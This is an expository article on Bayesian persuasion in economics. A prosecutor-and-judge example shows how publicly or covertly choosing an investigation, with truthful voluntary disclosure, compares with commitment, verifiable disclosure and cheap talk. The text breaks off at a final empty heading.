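# How choosing what to investigate can replace commitment when findings must be disclosed truthfully

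## Persuasion with commitment, and disclosure without it

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of influence through information. A sender decides how to investigate an unknown fact, and a receiver sees the result and takes an action that matters to both. The sender pays no bribes and makes no threats, and the receiver is rational and knows what the sender wants. The sender can still benefit just by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) set out the model, and *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) reviewed the work that followed, including applications to school grades, bank stress tests and police patrols.

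In older models, from the early 1980s, a sender already has the facts and can prove them, but may also stay silent. Under the conditions of those models, the sender reveals everything. Kamenica describes commitment as the difference between these models and Bayesian persuasion. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits, before it knows anything, to an investigation and to reporting the outcome honestly. That is a lot to ask of a real sender, and it combines several promises that a sender might keep or break separately.

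### The prosecutor and the judge

In the standard example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The state, the unknown fact that matters to the judge's decision, is whether the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor and judge both start with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent and cares equally about both, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets a payoff of 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Economists say a sender has transparent motives when the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, as it does here.

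An experiment is any investigation, described by the probability of each outcome in each state. (Many papers call it a signal.) In a courtroom it stands for decisions about whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The game runs in a fixed order:

1. The prosecutor chooses an experiment, and the judge sees which one.
2. Chance settles the state according to the prior, and then the outcome according to the experiment.
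3. The judge sees the outcome, updates her belief and gives her verdict.

Her updated belief, the posterior, follows from Bayes' rule. Writing π(s | guilty) for the probability of outcome s when the defendant is guilty, and similarly for innocent:

P(guilty | s) = 0.3 × π(s | guilty) / [0.3 × π(s | guilty) + 0.7 × π(s | innocent)]

With an uninformative experiment, the judge's probability of guilt stays at 0.3 and she always acquits, while an experiment that fully reveals the state leads her to convict 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor's best experiment flags every guilty defendant and flags an innocent one with probability 3/7. After a flag, the posterior probability of guilt is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough to convict. Without a flag, it is 0. Flags occur with probability 0.6, so the judge convicts 60 percent of the time even though she knows that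 70 percent of defendants are innocent.

Of 100 defendants, the experiment flags all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and it clears the other 40. The judge gives the right verdict in 70 cases: 30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had heard nothing and acquitted everyone. So on average the information doesn't benefit her, and the whole gain goes to the prosecutor.

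When the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, the judge is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. This assumption matters little. If he flags innocent defendants slightly less than 3/7 of the time, she strictly prefers to convict on a flag, and he can keep the probability of conviction as close to 0.6 as he likes.

### The best payoff on a graph

The prosecutor can't do better than this because Bayes' rule requires the judge's posteriors to average to the prior, which is 0.3. Here the posterior is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, so the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Every conviction needs a posterior of at least 0.5, so if the judge convicts with probability p, the average posterior is at least 0.5p. Since that average is 0.3, p cannot exceed 0.6.

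Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this averaging condition is the only constraint. If a set of posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, averages to the prior, some experiment produces exactly those posteriors with those probabilities. The probability of an outcome in a given state is the state's posterior probability after that outcome, times the overall probability of the outcome, divided by the state's prior probability. The experiment therefore flags guilty defendants with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 and innocent ones with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7. This means the sender can first choose a distribution of posteriors without considering forensic tests or witnesses.

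This lets us solve the problem with a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's posterior. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for every posterior below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. Each outcome of a two-outcome experiment corresponds to a point on the graph, and the experiment's value to the sender is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two points. Full revelation joins the points at posteriors 0 and 1, and that line has height 0.3 at the prior. The prosecutor's best experiment joins the points at 0 and 0.5, and that steeper line has height 0.6 at the prior.

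Doing this for every possible prior traces out the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that nowhere falls below the payoff graph. (Kamenica and Gentzkow call it the concave closure.) In the example, the envelope equals twice the probability of guilt up to 0.5 and 1 from there on. Its height at the prior, here 0.6, is the commitment payoff, the most the sender can get on average if it can bind itself in advance to an experiment and to reporting its outcome. The full-disclosure payoff, which the sender gets when the receiver always learns the state, is 0.3 here. The commitment outcome is the joint distribution of states and actions that produces the commitment payoff. In the example, the judge convicts every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones.

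Whether the sender can gain from persuasion depends on the shape of the sender's payoff as a function of the posterior. If it is concave, no experiment beats silence, and if it is convex, full disclosure is best. The prosecutor's payoff is a step function, which is neither. He gains because the judge acquits by default, so he loses nothing when news makes her surer of innocence, and he wins the case when news raises her belief in guilt to 0.5. For the same reason, his best experiment leaves her certain of innocence when she acquits, since he could win more cases by flagging any guilty defendants she would otherwise acquit. It also leaves her only just willing to convict when she convicts, since if she were any surer of guilt, he could flag more innocent people and still win.

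Two of the model's assumptions look stronger than they are. The first is that the prosecutor can discover the whole truth. Hardly any prosecutor can, but the analysis is unchanged if the state is redefined as the result of the most informative investigation available. The second is that he won't keep investigating after a disappointing result. Under the best experiment he has no reason to, because a flag already wins the conviction and a cleared defendant is certainly innocent.

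Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that the commitment payoff, here 0.6, is also the most the sender can get in any communication game, whatever the rules about what the sender may say, hide or commit to. This is because in any equilibrium (where neither side can gain by changing only its own behavior), the receiver's posteriors still average to the prior and she still acts on them in her own interest.

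### A sender who already knows and can prove it

Now suppose the prosecutor has no experiment to choose. He knows whether the defendant is guilty and holds the proof. Under verifiable disclosure, he may stay silent or be vague, but he cannot fabricate or misstate a finding.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a seller with a box of 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many there are, and any number on the label must be true. If the label reads "at least six," the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with even a few apples would have said so. Taking every message, including silence, to mean the worst it could for the seller is called a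 skeptical reading, and the chain of inference that ends with the seller disclosing everything is called unraveling. Grossman pointed out that the buyer needs no past dealings with the seller to reason this way and can simply ask which sellers would find it profitable to say so little.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave a short proof that a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product, and may conceal any of them, gains nothing by concealment. He can always reveal his data in full, so whatever he reports instead must leave the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would. But the buyer interprets reports correctly on average, so her estimates after his reports must have the same average as her estimates under full data. Estimates that are never lower than the full-data estimates and have the same average must equal them in every case,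 so the buyer learns everything relevant. The persuasion model has the same averaging condition, but here it works against the sender, because a vague report that raises the buyer's estimate for some salesmen must lower it for others, who would do better to reveal their data.

In the courtroom example, silence must lead to acquittal. If it sometimes led to conviction, the prosecutor would keep silent about every innocent defendant, so silence would cover all 70 innocent cases and at most 30 guilty ones. The probability of guilt after silence would then be at most 0.3, and the judge would acquit. A prosecutor who can prove guilt therefore does so. The judge convicts every guilty defendant and no innocent ones, so the probability of conviction is 0.3, which is the prosecutor's payoff under full disclosure.

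The informed prosecutor can describe a policy that would give him a conviction rate of 0.6. He would stay silent about all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and prove the innocence of the other 40. The judge's posterior probability of guilt after silence would then be 0.5, enough to convict. But in the 40 cases where the prosecutor is supposed to prove innocence, he knows that disclosing the proof would lead to an acquittal and withholding it would lead to a conviction, so he has a reason to withhold it. The judge can work this out too. A binding promise made in advance would have held the prosecutor to the policy.

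Unraveling also rests on the strong assumption that the receiver knows the sender has the information. Milgrom said explicitly that his buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", and so can detect when the salesman is withholding something. He suggested a model in which the number of pieces of data is random and the buyer cannot verify it, but left that model for others to develop.

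### Words without proof

The weakest kind of communication is talk that the receiver cannot check, which economists call cheap talk. Grossman contrasted a claim about the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. If sellers cannot prove their claims or offer a substitute for proof, such as a warranty, good and bad products sell for the same price.

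The prosecutor fares worse. If some form of words could win a conviction, he would use it in every case, so it would carry no information and the judge would still put the probability of guilt at 0.3. Kamenica and Lin (2024) note in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that the only equilibrium outcome is that she ignores him and always acquits, which gives him a payoff of 0.

In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) showed that the value of unverifiable talk to a sender with transparent motives lies on the quasiconcave envelope of the payoff graph. With two states, this envelope fills in dips between two higher stretches but does not draw sloping lines from low points to high ones. This is because a sender who can say anything uses only the messages that pay best, so they must all pay the same. For example, an adviser who earns the same fee if the client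 picks either of two projects, and nothing if the client picks neither, can credibly say which is better. The prosecutor's graph has no dip to fill, so his envelope is the graph itself, and its height at 0.3 is 0.

Kamenica and Lin show that, for almost all preferences and with finitely many actions and states, a sender does strictly better with commitment than with cheap talk if and only if its best experiment has to randomize, as the prosecutor's does when it flags some innocent defendants and clears others. Part of the intuition is that a sender whose best experiment gives a single definite outcome in each state has no wish to lie, so it doesn't need commitment. If the sender preferred, in some state, an action that the receiver takes after a different outcome, it could have produced that other outcome with a small probability in that state without changing how the receiver responds, and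 the experiment would not have been the best.

They also show that with two actions and many states, commitment adds nothing for about a quarter of all possible preferences but helps for the rest. Their result concerns talk without proof, though, so it doesn't show that a sender who can prove things also needs commitment. Randomization also doesn't account for all of the benefit of commitment. A prosecutor who can commit but may only use experiments with a definite outcome in each state would choose full revelation and get 0.3, compared with 0 from talk.

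### The three parts of commitment

Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, split the commitment assumption into three logically distinct parts. The receiver knows which experiment the sender chose. The sender reports everything it finds. And the sender cannot fake or misreport a finding. When the receiver sees the experiment, the choice is public; when she sees only what the sender discloses, it is covert. Set against these parts, the three versions of the courtroom look like this:

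| The prosecutor's situation | Judge sees the choice of experiment | He must report everything | He cannot fake findings | Probability of conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binds himself to an experiment and a report | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.6 |
| Knows the state and can prove it | There is no choice | No | Yes | 0.3 |
| Knows the state and can prove nothing | There is no choice | No | No | 0 |

Institutions sometimes supply one part without the others. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 ruling in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favorable to the accused. The ruling still leaves prosecutors free to decide what to look for. They also point to medical journals that require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients, which makes the choice of experiment visible.

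Verifiability seems hard to give up. If the prosecutor orders the best experiment in open court but nobody can check his report of the result, he reports a flag every time, and the judge ignores the report and acquits. He could persuade the judge only if he had some outside incentive to be truthful, such as a reputation for honesty that he wants to protect. Arieli and Stewart cite work in which such a reputation restores the commitment payoff, at least approximately and under some conditions.

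The other two parts are less clear. Between the first row of the table and the second, the prosecutor becomes free to withhold findings and loses the chance to choose an experiment. The fall from 0.6 to 0.3 comes from the second change, because he now knows too much and has no half-informative finding that he could honestly show the judge. The freedom to withhold is not the cause, since she ends up knowing the truth in every case. If he could choose his investigation again, but still could not fake its result, would he need a duty to report what it found in order to get back to 0.6? And would the judge need to see which investigation he had chosen?

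## Choosing the experiment in public and disclosing voluntarily

The prosecutor needs no duty to report, provided the judge can see which investigation he chose. Kamenica and Gentzkow stated this as an extension of their model. The game now runs as follows:

1. The prosecutor chooses an experiment, and the judge sees which one.
2. The prosecutor alone sees the outcome.
3. He sends the judge a message, which may be as vague as he likes as long as the true outcome is among those it allows.
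4. The judge, knowing the experiment and the message, gives her verdict.

Silence is the vaguest message, since it is consistent with every outcome of the experiment. Kamenica and Gentzkow claim that the game with voluntary disclosure has the same set of equilibrium outcomes as the game in which the sender must report everything, whatever the two parties want and whatever prior they share. Kamenica credits this equivalence to Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Disclosure of endogenous information* (2017).

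### Why every equilibrium gives him 0.6

Being free to withhold findings cannot raise the prosecutor's payoff above 0.6, the most he can get in any communication game. This limit applies here because, in equilibrium, the judge's inferences are correct on average, both when he shows her findings and when he stays silent.

He can also guarantee himself 0.6. He publicly chooses the test that flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, then shows the judge every flag. She knows how the test works, so a flag puts her posterior at 0.5 and she convicts, however she would have interpreted silence. Flags occur with probability 0.6, and because he could always choose this plan, his equilibrium payoff must be at least that high.

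The same two steps work for any sender. The sender's payoff can't exceed the height of the concave envelope at the prior, and the sender can reach that height by choosing the best experiment and proving whatever it finds. The upper limit depends on the receiver interpreting silence correctly, but to guarantee the sender that payoff, she only has to understand what she is shown. A judge who misread silence might let the prosecutor win more than 60 percent of cases, but she couldn't stop him from winning at least that many.

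The test clears the defendant in 40 cases out of 100, and the prosecutor loses nothing by staying silent in those cases. If silence led to conviction, he would stay silent in all 40. Even if he also withheld every flag, the probability of guilt after silence would be only 0.3, so the judge would acquit. Silence therefore leads to acquittal, and the prosecutor discloses every flag.

All this assumes that the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5. Kamenica notes that if an equilibrium leaves the receiver indifferent with positive probability, she must then choose the action the sender prefers. If the judge acquitted at 0.5, the prosecutor could still bring the probability of conviction close to 0.6 by flagging slightly fewer innocent defendants. But he could always get closer, so he would have no best choice and there would be no equilibrium.

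For other senders, this argument needs each action the sender wants the receiver to take to be strictly best for her at some posterior. The sender can then shift its posteriors slightly toward those where she strictly prefers the action, and lose almost nothing. If she is at best indifferent between an action and an alternative, the sender must rely on her to break the tie in its favor.

### When the outcomes match as well

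An equilibrium that gives the sender the commitment payoff must also produce a commitment outcome. The courtroom example has only one such outcome, because the conviction rate reaches 0.6 only if every conviction happens at a posterior of exactly 0.5 and every acquittal at 0. A duty to report therefore changes neither the share of guilty defendants the judge convicts nor the share of innocent ones.

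Other problems have several commitment outcomes, and the receiver's payoff can differ between them. Suppose the judge has a third verdict, conviction on a lesser charge, which she prefers when the probability of guilt is between 0.25 and 0.5 and which is worth half a conviction to the prosecutor. The usual test still gives him an expected payoff of 0.6. So does a test that leaves the posterior at 0.25 with probability 0.8 and at 0.5 with probability 0.2, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The prosecutor is indifferent between the two tests, but the judge prefers the usual one because it also splits the second test's 0.25 cases evenly into cases at 0 and cases at 0.5, and she could use that information to give better verdicts. Under the theorem, both outcomes are possible with either reporting rule, but it doesn't determine which will occur.

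That claim also requires every commitment outcome to remain achievable when disclosure is voluntary. When the sender's motives are transparent, a receiver who reads vague messages skeptically ensures this, because the sender then gains nothing by being vague.

If the sender's payoff also depends on the state, there may be no such reading. A sender that has found A might want the receiver to believe B, while a sender that has found B might want her to believe A. If she takes silence to mean A, she tempts the sender that found B, and the reverse is also true. The two bounds on the sender's payoff solve this problem:

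- After the sender has publicly chosen its best experiment, the rest of the game has some equilibrium, at least when there are finitely many findings and actions.
- In that equilibrium, the sender does at least as well with each finding as it would by proving it.
- It can't do better with any of them, because its average payoff would then exceed the commitment payoff.
- So the receiver's responses in that equilibrium already make every vague message worth no more to the sender than proof. If the sender switches to proving everything while her responses stay the same, it has no reason to switch back.

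### Why choosing the question replaces the promise

The prosecutor who already knew the truth could also withhold it but could not lie, and he won only 30 percent of cases. To win more, he needed something he could prove about the 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, but not about the other 40. He had nothing like that because there were only two states, guilty and innocent, so he could prove the same things about every innocent defendant.

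The flag from the public test supplies the missing evidence. When a flag appears, the prosecutor himself thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely, and he has no more precise information to reveal or hide. When the test clears the defendant, he would want to show the judge a flag but has none.

The informed prosecutor's plan failed because it required him to prove innocence in 40 cases where silence would have won him a conviction. With the public test, he no longer has to act against his interests. He can stay silent in those 40 cases and the judge will still acquit, because she knows which test he ran and that he would have shown her a flag if he had one. The test leaves him partly ignorant, but he chooses it before he has any results, when choosing it is in his interest because it doubles his conviction rate.

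### What the proof takes for granted

The prosecutor starts with no private knowledge. If he had some, his choice of test could reveal part of it to the judge, and prosecutors who knew different things might want different tests. The judge also sees which test he chooses. If she saw only a flag, her interpretation would depend on which test she thought had produced it.

In the general proof, the sender can prove any finding, but in the courtroom he does just as well if he can prove only a flag, the favorable finding. If he could prove only a clear result, he would again win no cases. He would never volunteer a clear result, so he would always be silent, and the judge would still put the probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquit.

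The last condition is that the sender can design any experiment it likes, free of charge. Costs change the calculation, and so does a limited menu of tests. Suppose the only test available compares fibers from the crime scene with the defendant's coat, and 100 defendants divide like this:

| Test result | Defendants | Guilty among them | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong match | 20 | 18 | 0.9 |
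| Weak match | 30 | 12 | 0.4 |
| No match | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If the prosecutor must report everything, the judge convicts only the 20 defendants with a strong match. If he may be vague, there is an equilibrium in which he truthfully reports "a match" without giving its strength. This covers 50 defendants, 30 of them guilty, so the judge convicts all 50. There is also an equilibrium in which she takes an unspecified match to be a weak one, and he gets only 20 convictions again. A duty to report everything therefore hurts him here. It wouldn't if he could choose any test, because he could choose one that shows only whether there is a match, or better still the one that wins him 60 percent of cases. The equivalence holds because a sender can achieve as much by running a less informative experiment as by reporting its findings vaguely.

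### Investigating step by step

The prosecutor can run a series of ordinary tests in public and choose when to stop, instead of designing a single ideal test. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite a 2007 model by Brocas and Carrillo with two states, in which a sender controls the flow of public information from a sequence of tests that are equally accurate in both states.

Suppose each test gives the right answer with probability 0.7. An incriminating result then multiplies the odds of guilt by 7/3, and an exculpatory result divides them by 7/3. The odds start at 3/7, so the judge convicts once incriminating results outnumber exculpatory ones by one. The prosecutor keeps testing until that happens. If he can run only one test, he wins 42 percent of cases. If he can run up to three, he wins about 51 percent. With no limit on time or money, incriminating results eventually outnumber exculpatory ones for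 every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, the same outcome he would get with commitment.

He reaches it without promising when to stop, because he gains nothing from another test once he has won and risks nothing by testing until then. But the exact match depends on the accuracy of the tests. If each is right two-thirds of the time, a lead of one brings the posterior to about 0.46, which isn't enough, and a lead of two brings it to about 0.63, which is more than he needs. Because he can't stop at exactly 0.5, he wins only 47.5 percent of cases even with unlimited testing.

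### Do disclosure requirements change anything?

Kamenica and Gentzkow used the ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* to justify assuming that the judge sees everything the prosecutor finds. When the prosecutor chooses his test freely and in public, the assumption doesn't need the ruling. A rule that forces him to disclose some or all of his findings still lets him show everything, and the judge's posteriors still average to 0.3, so the prosecutor's payoff is 0.6 with or without the rule.

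The ruling matters more when the prosecutor comes across evidence he didn't look for. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of an unexpected witness. If she helps the defense, *Brady* requires him to report her even though he would rather not. He could have avoided an unwelcome test result by choosing a different test, but that choice wouldn't have kept the witness from coming forward.

Gentzkow and Kamenica make the broader claim that disclosure requirements leave the set of equilibrium outcomes unchanged even when several senders each publicly choose what to investigate. In the courtroom example, suppose a defense lawyer who wants acquittals also chooses a test. The prosecutor can always choose a fully revealing test and prove guilt in the 30 guilty cases, so the conviction rate can't fall below 0.3. The lawyer can do the same and prove innocence in the other 70, so it can't rise above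 0.3. The equilibrium conviction rate is therefore 0.3, half what it is when only the prosecutor investigates, whether or not the law requires either side to disclose.

Part of the general reasoning for one sender applies directly to several. Suppose all the senders have transparent motives and a set of experiments is an equilibrium when the law requires full disclosure. Without the requirement, the receiver can read any sender's vague message as the finding that would be worst for that sender, given what the others have shown her. No sender then gains by withholding, whichever experiments they have all chosen, so each faces the same choice of experiment as before and the set remains an equilibrium. The argument for the converse is that a sender who plans to withhold something could have run a coarser experiment that never revealed it. This argument needs more care with several senders, because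 when one changes its experiment, the others may change what they disclose.

### When the information comes from outside

A sender that learns the state without choosing an experiment can also do as well as with commitment, but under narrower conditions. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, study informed senders with transparent motives facing a receiver who has finitely many actions. Such a sender can reach the commitment payoff in equilibrium if and only if some commitment outcome meets two conditions. It must lead to a single action in each state, and in every state the sender must do at least as well as by revealing that state. The prosecutor's best outcome fails the first condition because it convicts some innocent defendants and acquits others. It could meet that condition if the state were more detailed, for example if he also knew and could prove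 each defendant's exact height, which is unrelated to guilt. He could then truthfully say "he is guilty, or he is among the shortest three-sevenths of innocent men," and the judge, at a posterior of 0.5, could convict. But full revelation, with a payoff of 0.3, would also remain an equilibrium, so 0.6 is at best one of several equilibrium payoffs for the informed prosecutor. It is the only one when he chooses a test in public. Titova and Zhang also find that if chance determines which statements the sender can prove, a commitment outcome only has to meet the second condition. The prosecutor's outcome does, and the flag that appears for only some innocent defendants is this kind of random evidence.

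In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) study markets and contracts in which an informed sender does worst by revealing everything. For example, a buyer who proves exactly how much she would pay lets the seller charge her that much. A sender in this position therefore never gains by switching from a vaguer message to full proof. In these settings, any pair of payoffs that the two sides could get under some choice of information can also arise, at least approximately, in an equilibrium with voluntary disclosure. These equilibria include bad outcomes for the sender as well as good ones, so she may do as well as she would with commitment but isn't guaranteed to.

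### How much the equivalence matters

In his review, Kamenica doubts that the equivalence is "especially important." He argues that in most applications the model with full commitment is closer to the institution under study. This fairly describes many of his examples. A school may know each student's ability and publish a policy of giving only coarse grades. That policy is a commitment, because the school doesn't choose to stay ignorant and then decide student by student what to disclose. In a model of speed traps, the police choose how predictable their patrols are and drivers learn the pattern for themselves, so the police have no private finding to withhold.

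But other examples fit the voluntary version better. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention tobacco companies that commission studies of the health effects of smoking, and drug makers that must submit a trial's design to the US Food and Drug Administration before they run it. In both cases outsiders can see that a study is under way and can check its results afterward, but the company may see the results first and would prefer to publish only the good ones. A model that assumes full reporting can't show whether the freedom to withhold results matters. The equivalence implies that it doesn't, as long as the company started with no private knowledge, could design the study as it liked and can prove what it found. Under those conditions, a public register of study designs makes a separate duty to publish results unnecessary.

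Kamenica therefore questions how often the voluntary version describes a real institution, and he seems right that it rarely does for schools and patrols. For company research, the harder question is whether the conditions hold. A drug maker usually knows something about its drug before the trial begins, and may be able to run a small private study before registering a large public one.

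## Choosing one experiment in secret

Suppose now that the prosecutor still runs a single test, but the judge doesn't see which one and sees only what he shows her afterward. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies this kind of covert choice. Its examples are managers who report to a chief executive on their own divisions, advisers who earn commission, and partisan journalists with confidential sources. They can all investigate unobserved, but they are limited in how far they can misreport what they find.

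The prosecutor loses nothing by choosing his test in secret if every result comes with a certificate stating the exact posterior it supports, as a lab report might if it included the test's error rates. He can run the usual test, which leaves the posterior at 0 or 0.5, and show the judge a certificate of 0.5 whenever he gets a flag. She can rely on the certificate without having seen him choose the test, so she convicts, and he still gets his commitment payoff of 0.6.

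She does have to know that he ran only one test. If he could repeat the test in secret until it produced a flag, the flag would be weaker evidence than its certificate stated. Arieli and Stewart study this problem.

### What a message can prove

Most certificates are less precise. A rating agency gives a grade, and an auditor may confirm only that a figure is above some threshold. Escudé represents these limits with a verifiability structure, which lists the messages available to the sender after each finding. In his model there are two states, and a finding matters only through the posterior s that it leaves the sender with. M(s) is the set of messages the sender can send at that posterior, and the receiver knows M. Several familiar situations fit this description:

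- Under a duty to report, the only message available at posterior s is s itself.
- Under full verifiability, the sender can prove s but may also have other options, such as silence.
- In cheap talk, the same messages are available at every posterior.
- With grades, the sender must show the grade for the range that contains s.
- With thresholds, the sender can prove that s is at least some level and can always claim a lower one.

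Since the messages depend only on the posterior, the sender can prove something about the state, but all it can prove about its experiment is that the experiment could have produced such a finding. Escudé defends this assumption by arguing that a third party can often check a fact but can rarely check how someone found it. He also assumes that the sender can run any experiment for free and never gets a lower payoff when the receiver's posterior rises.

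A message's floor is the lowest posterior at which the sender could have sent it. For example, a grade that covers posteriors from 0.4 up to 0.7 has a floor of 0.4. Silence has a floor of 0 if the sender may stay silent whatever it finds.

### Why a generous reading fails

Suppose the prosecutor's certificates come in three grades: low for posteriors below 0.4, middle for 0.4 up to 0.7, and high for 0.7 and above. The flag from his usual test leaves the posterior at 0.5, so it gets a middle grade. The judge can't tell 0.5 from any other posterior in that range. Suppose she assumes he ran the usual test and convicts on a middle grade.

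He then has a reason to switch to a test that leaves the posterior at 0 or 0.4. This test also earns a middle grade when it flags a defendant, and it flags 0.3 / 0.4 = 75 percent of defendants instead of 60 percent. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 guilty ones and 45 innocent ones. The judge sees the same certificate as before, so she can't detect the switch. If she still convicted on a middle grade, she would convict all 75 and be wrong more often than right. She can work this out in advance, so she takes a middle grade to mean 0.4 and acquits.

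She can't fix the problem with the middle grade by convicting on only some of these certificates. The prosecutor would value every middle grade equally, however strong the evidence behind it. He would therefore still choose the weakest evidence that qualifies, since he can find it most often.

A high grade is different because even the lowest posterior that earns one, 0.7, is enough for a conviction. The prosecutor again chooses the weakest evidence that qualifies, using a test that leaves the posterior at either 0 or 0.7. The test flags 0.3 / 0.7 = 3/7 of defendants, or about 43 percent. The judge convicts everyone it flags, which per 100 defendants means all 30 guilty ones and about 13 innocent ones.

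The prosecutor may also be tempted to switch to a test whose bad findings are worse. Suppose his test left the posterior at 0.2 or 0.7. He would get a high grade in only 20 percent of cases. If he switched to a test that left it at 0 or 0.7, he would get a high grade in 43 percent of cases, and bad findings would still earn a low grade. The posteriors must average to 0.3, so lowering the bad one allows the good one to occur more often.

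Escudé describes both switches as worsening the meaning of a message. They lead to his main theorem, which covers every equilibrium in which some message gives the sender a different payoff from the one it would get at the prior. In any such equilibrium:

- Every posterior the sender actually reaches is the floor of the message it then sends.
- The receiver takes every message she actually gets to mean its floor, so her reading is as skeptical as it could be.
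- The receiver learns everything the sender learned.

The third property follows from the others, because when the sender uses a message only at its floor, the receiver learns the sender's exact posterior from that message.

The payoff graph illustrates the proof. In equilibrium, the points for the sender's findings lie on one upward-sloping line, because the sender would drop any finding that fell below it. If the sender could get the same message at a lower posterior, the point for that finding would move left at the same height and end up above the line, so the sender would gain by switching. In equilibrium, every point must therefore already be at the lowest posterior that allows its message.

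This is unraveling, but for a different reason than with Grossman's seller of apples, who would have claimed more if he had more. A high grade means 0.7 because the prosecutor never looked for anything stronger. The judge isn't misled about what the prosecutor found, and the prosecutor influences the judge only by deciding what not to find out.

### The skeptical payoff graph

The theorem lets us calculate the sender's payoff much as we did with commitment. First redraw the payoff graph. At each posterior, the sender picks the available message with the highest floor, and the height of the new graph is the sender's payoff when the receiver believes that floor:

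v_M(s) = v(highest floor among the messages in M(s))

Here v is the original payoff graph. The sender's equilibrium payoff is the height of the concave envelope of v_M at the prior. With the three grades, the prosecutor's v jumps from 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5, but v_M doesn't jump until 0.7, because a posterior of 0.6 gets only a middle grade. The envelope of v_M rises in a straight line from 0 at posterior 0 to 1 at posterior 0.7, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 3/7.

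The same calculation gives the results for other kinds of certificate:

| What the certificate shows about the posterior | Lowest floor that wins a conviction | Probability of conviction | Correct verdicts per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact value | 0.5 | 0.6 | 70 |
| Whether it is at least 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 70 |
| Which range it is in, split at 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 87 |
| Whether guilt is certain | 1 | 0.3 | 100 |
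| Whether it is at least 0.4 | None | 0 | 70 |

A pass/fail certificate with a cutoff of 0.5 serves the prosecutor as well as an exact one, because 0.5 is the only favorable finding he wants to prove. It also serves him better than a certificate with three grades, even though it has fewer categories.

With the three grades, secrecy hurts the prosecutor and helps the judge. If she could see his choice, he would run the usual test, and she would know that a middle grade meant a 0.5 probability of guilt. He would win 60 percent of cases, and she would get 70 percent of verdicts right. When he chooses in secret, he wins 43 percent and she gets 87 percent right. He would like to promise to run the usual test, but she could not check that he had kept his promise.

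In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) also find that secrecy helps the receiver, in a model where the sender pays both to learn and to have its findings certified. The sender prefers not to learn anything if the receiver can see its investigation, but may be tempted to investigate if the receiver can't. Secrecy doesn't always help the receiver. With the certificate in the last row of the table, secrecy takes the prosecutor from 0.6 to 0 and leaves the judge with the same 70 correct verdicts. Secrecy can also change which test the sender chooses when a test may produce nothing to disclose. In Shishkin's *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (2023), more reliable evidence moves the pass mark of a pass/fail test in one direction if the choice is public and in the other if it is secret.

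### When the sender can't prove good news

In the last row of the table, persuasion fails completely. Even if the prosecutor discovers that a defendant is certainly guilty, he can show the judge only a certificate that the posterior is at least 0.4. She assumes the lowest posterior the certificate allows, 0.4, and acquits.

Escudé's condition for avoiding this is that the sender can prove news better than the prior, meaning that some message's floor gives the sender a higher payoff than the prior does. Under this condition, every equilibrium has the three properties in the theorem, and the sender's payoff is unique. To see why, suppose the judge expects the prosecutor with three grades not to investigate. He could instead run the test that leaves the posterior at 0 or 0.7, and a high grade would win the case whatever she had expected.

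When the condition fails, the sender's best equilibrium is to learn nothing and get its payoff at the prior. The condition always fails in cheap talk, because every message has a floor of 0.

An extra way of proving things can hurt the sender, even though she need not use it. Escudé gives an example of this with a prior of 0.5. Suppose an adviser's client invests nothing if the probability that a fund is good is below 0.4, a small amount if it is at least 0.4 but below 0.8, and a large amount if it is 0.8 or higher. The adviser earns 0, 2 or 3 respectively. If she can prove nothing, the client ignores what she says and invests a small amount, so she earns 2.

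Now suppose she can prove it whenever the probability is at least 0.9. If the client still took silence to mean that she hadn't looked, and made a small investment, the adviser would secretly look for the proof, show it if she found it, and otherwise stay silent. The client therefore takes silence to mean that she looked and failed. The adviser's best experiment now leaves the posterior at 0 or 0.9. She finds the proof with probability 0.5 / 0.9 = 5/9, and earns 3 if she does and nothing otherwise, for an average of 5/3. That is less than the 2 she earned when she could prove nothing, so she would be better off if she could show that she hadn't looked.

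### Which certificates each side would choose

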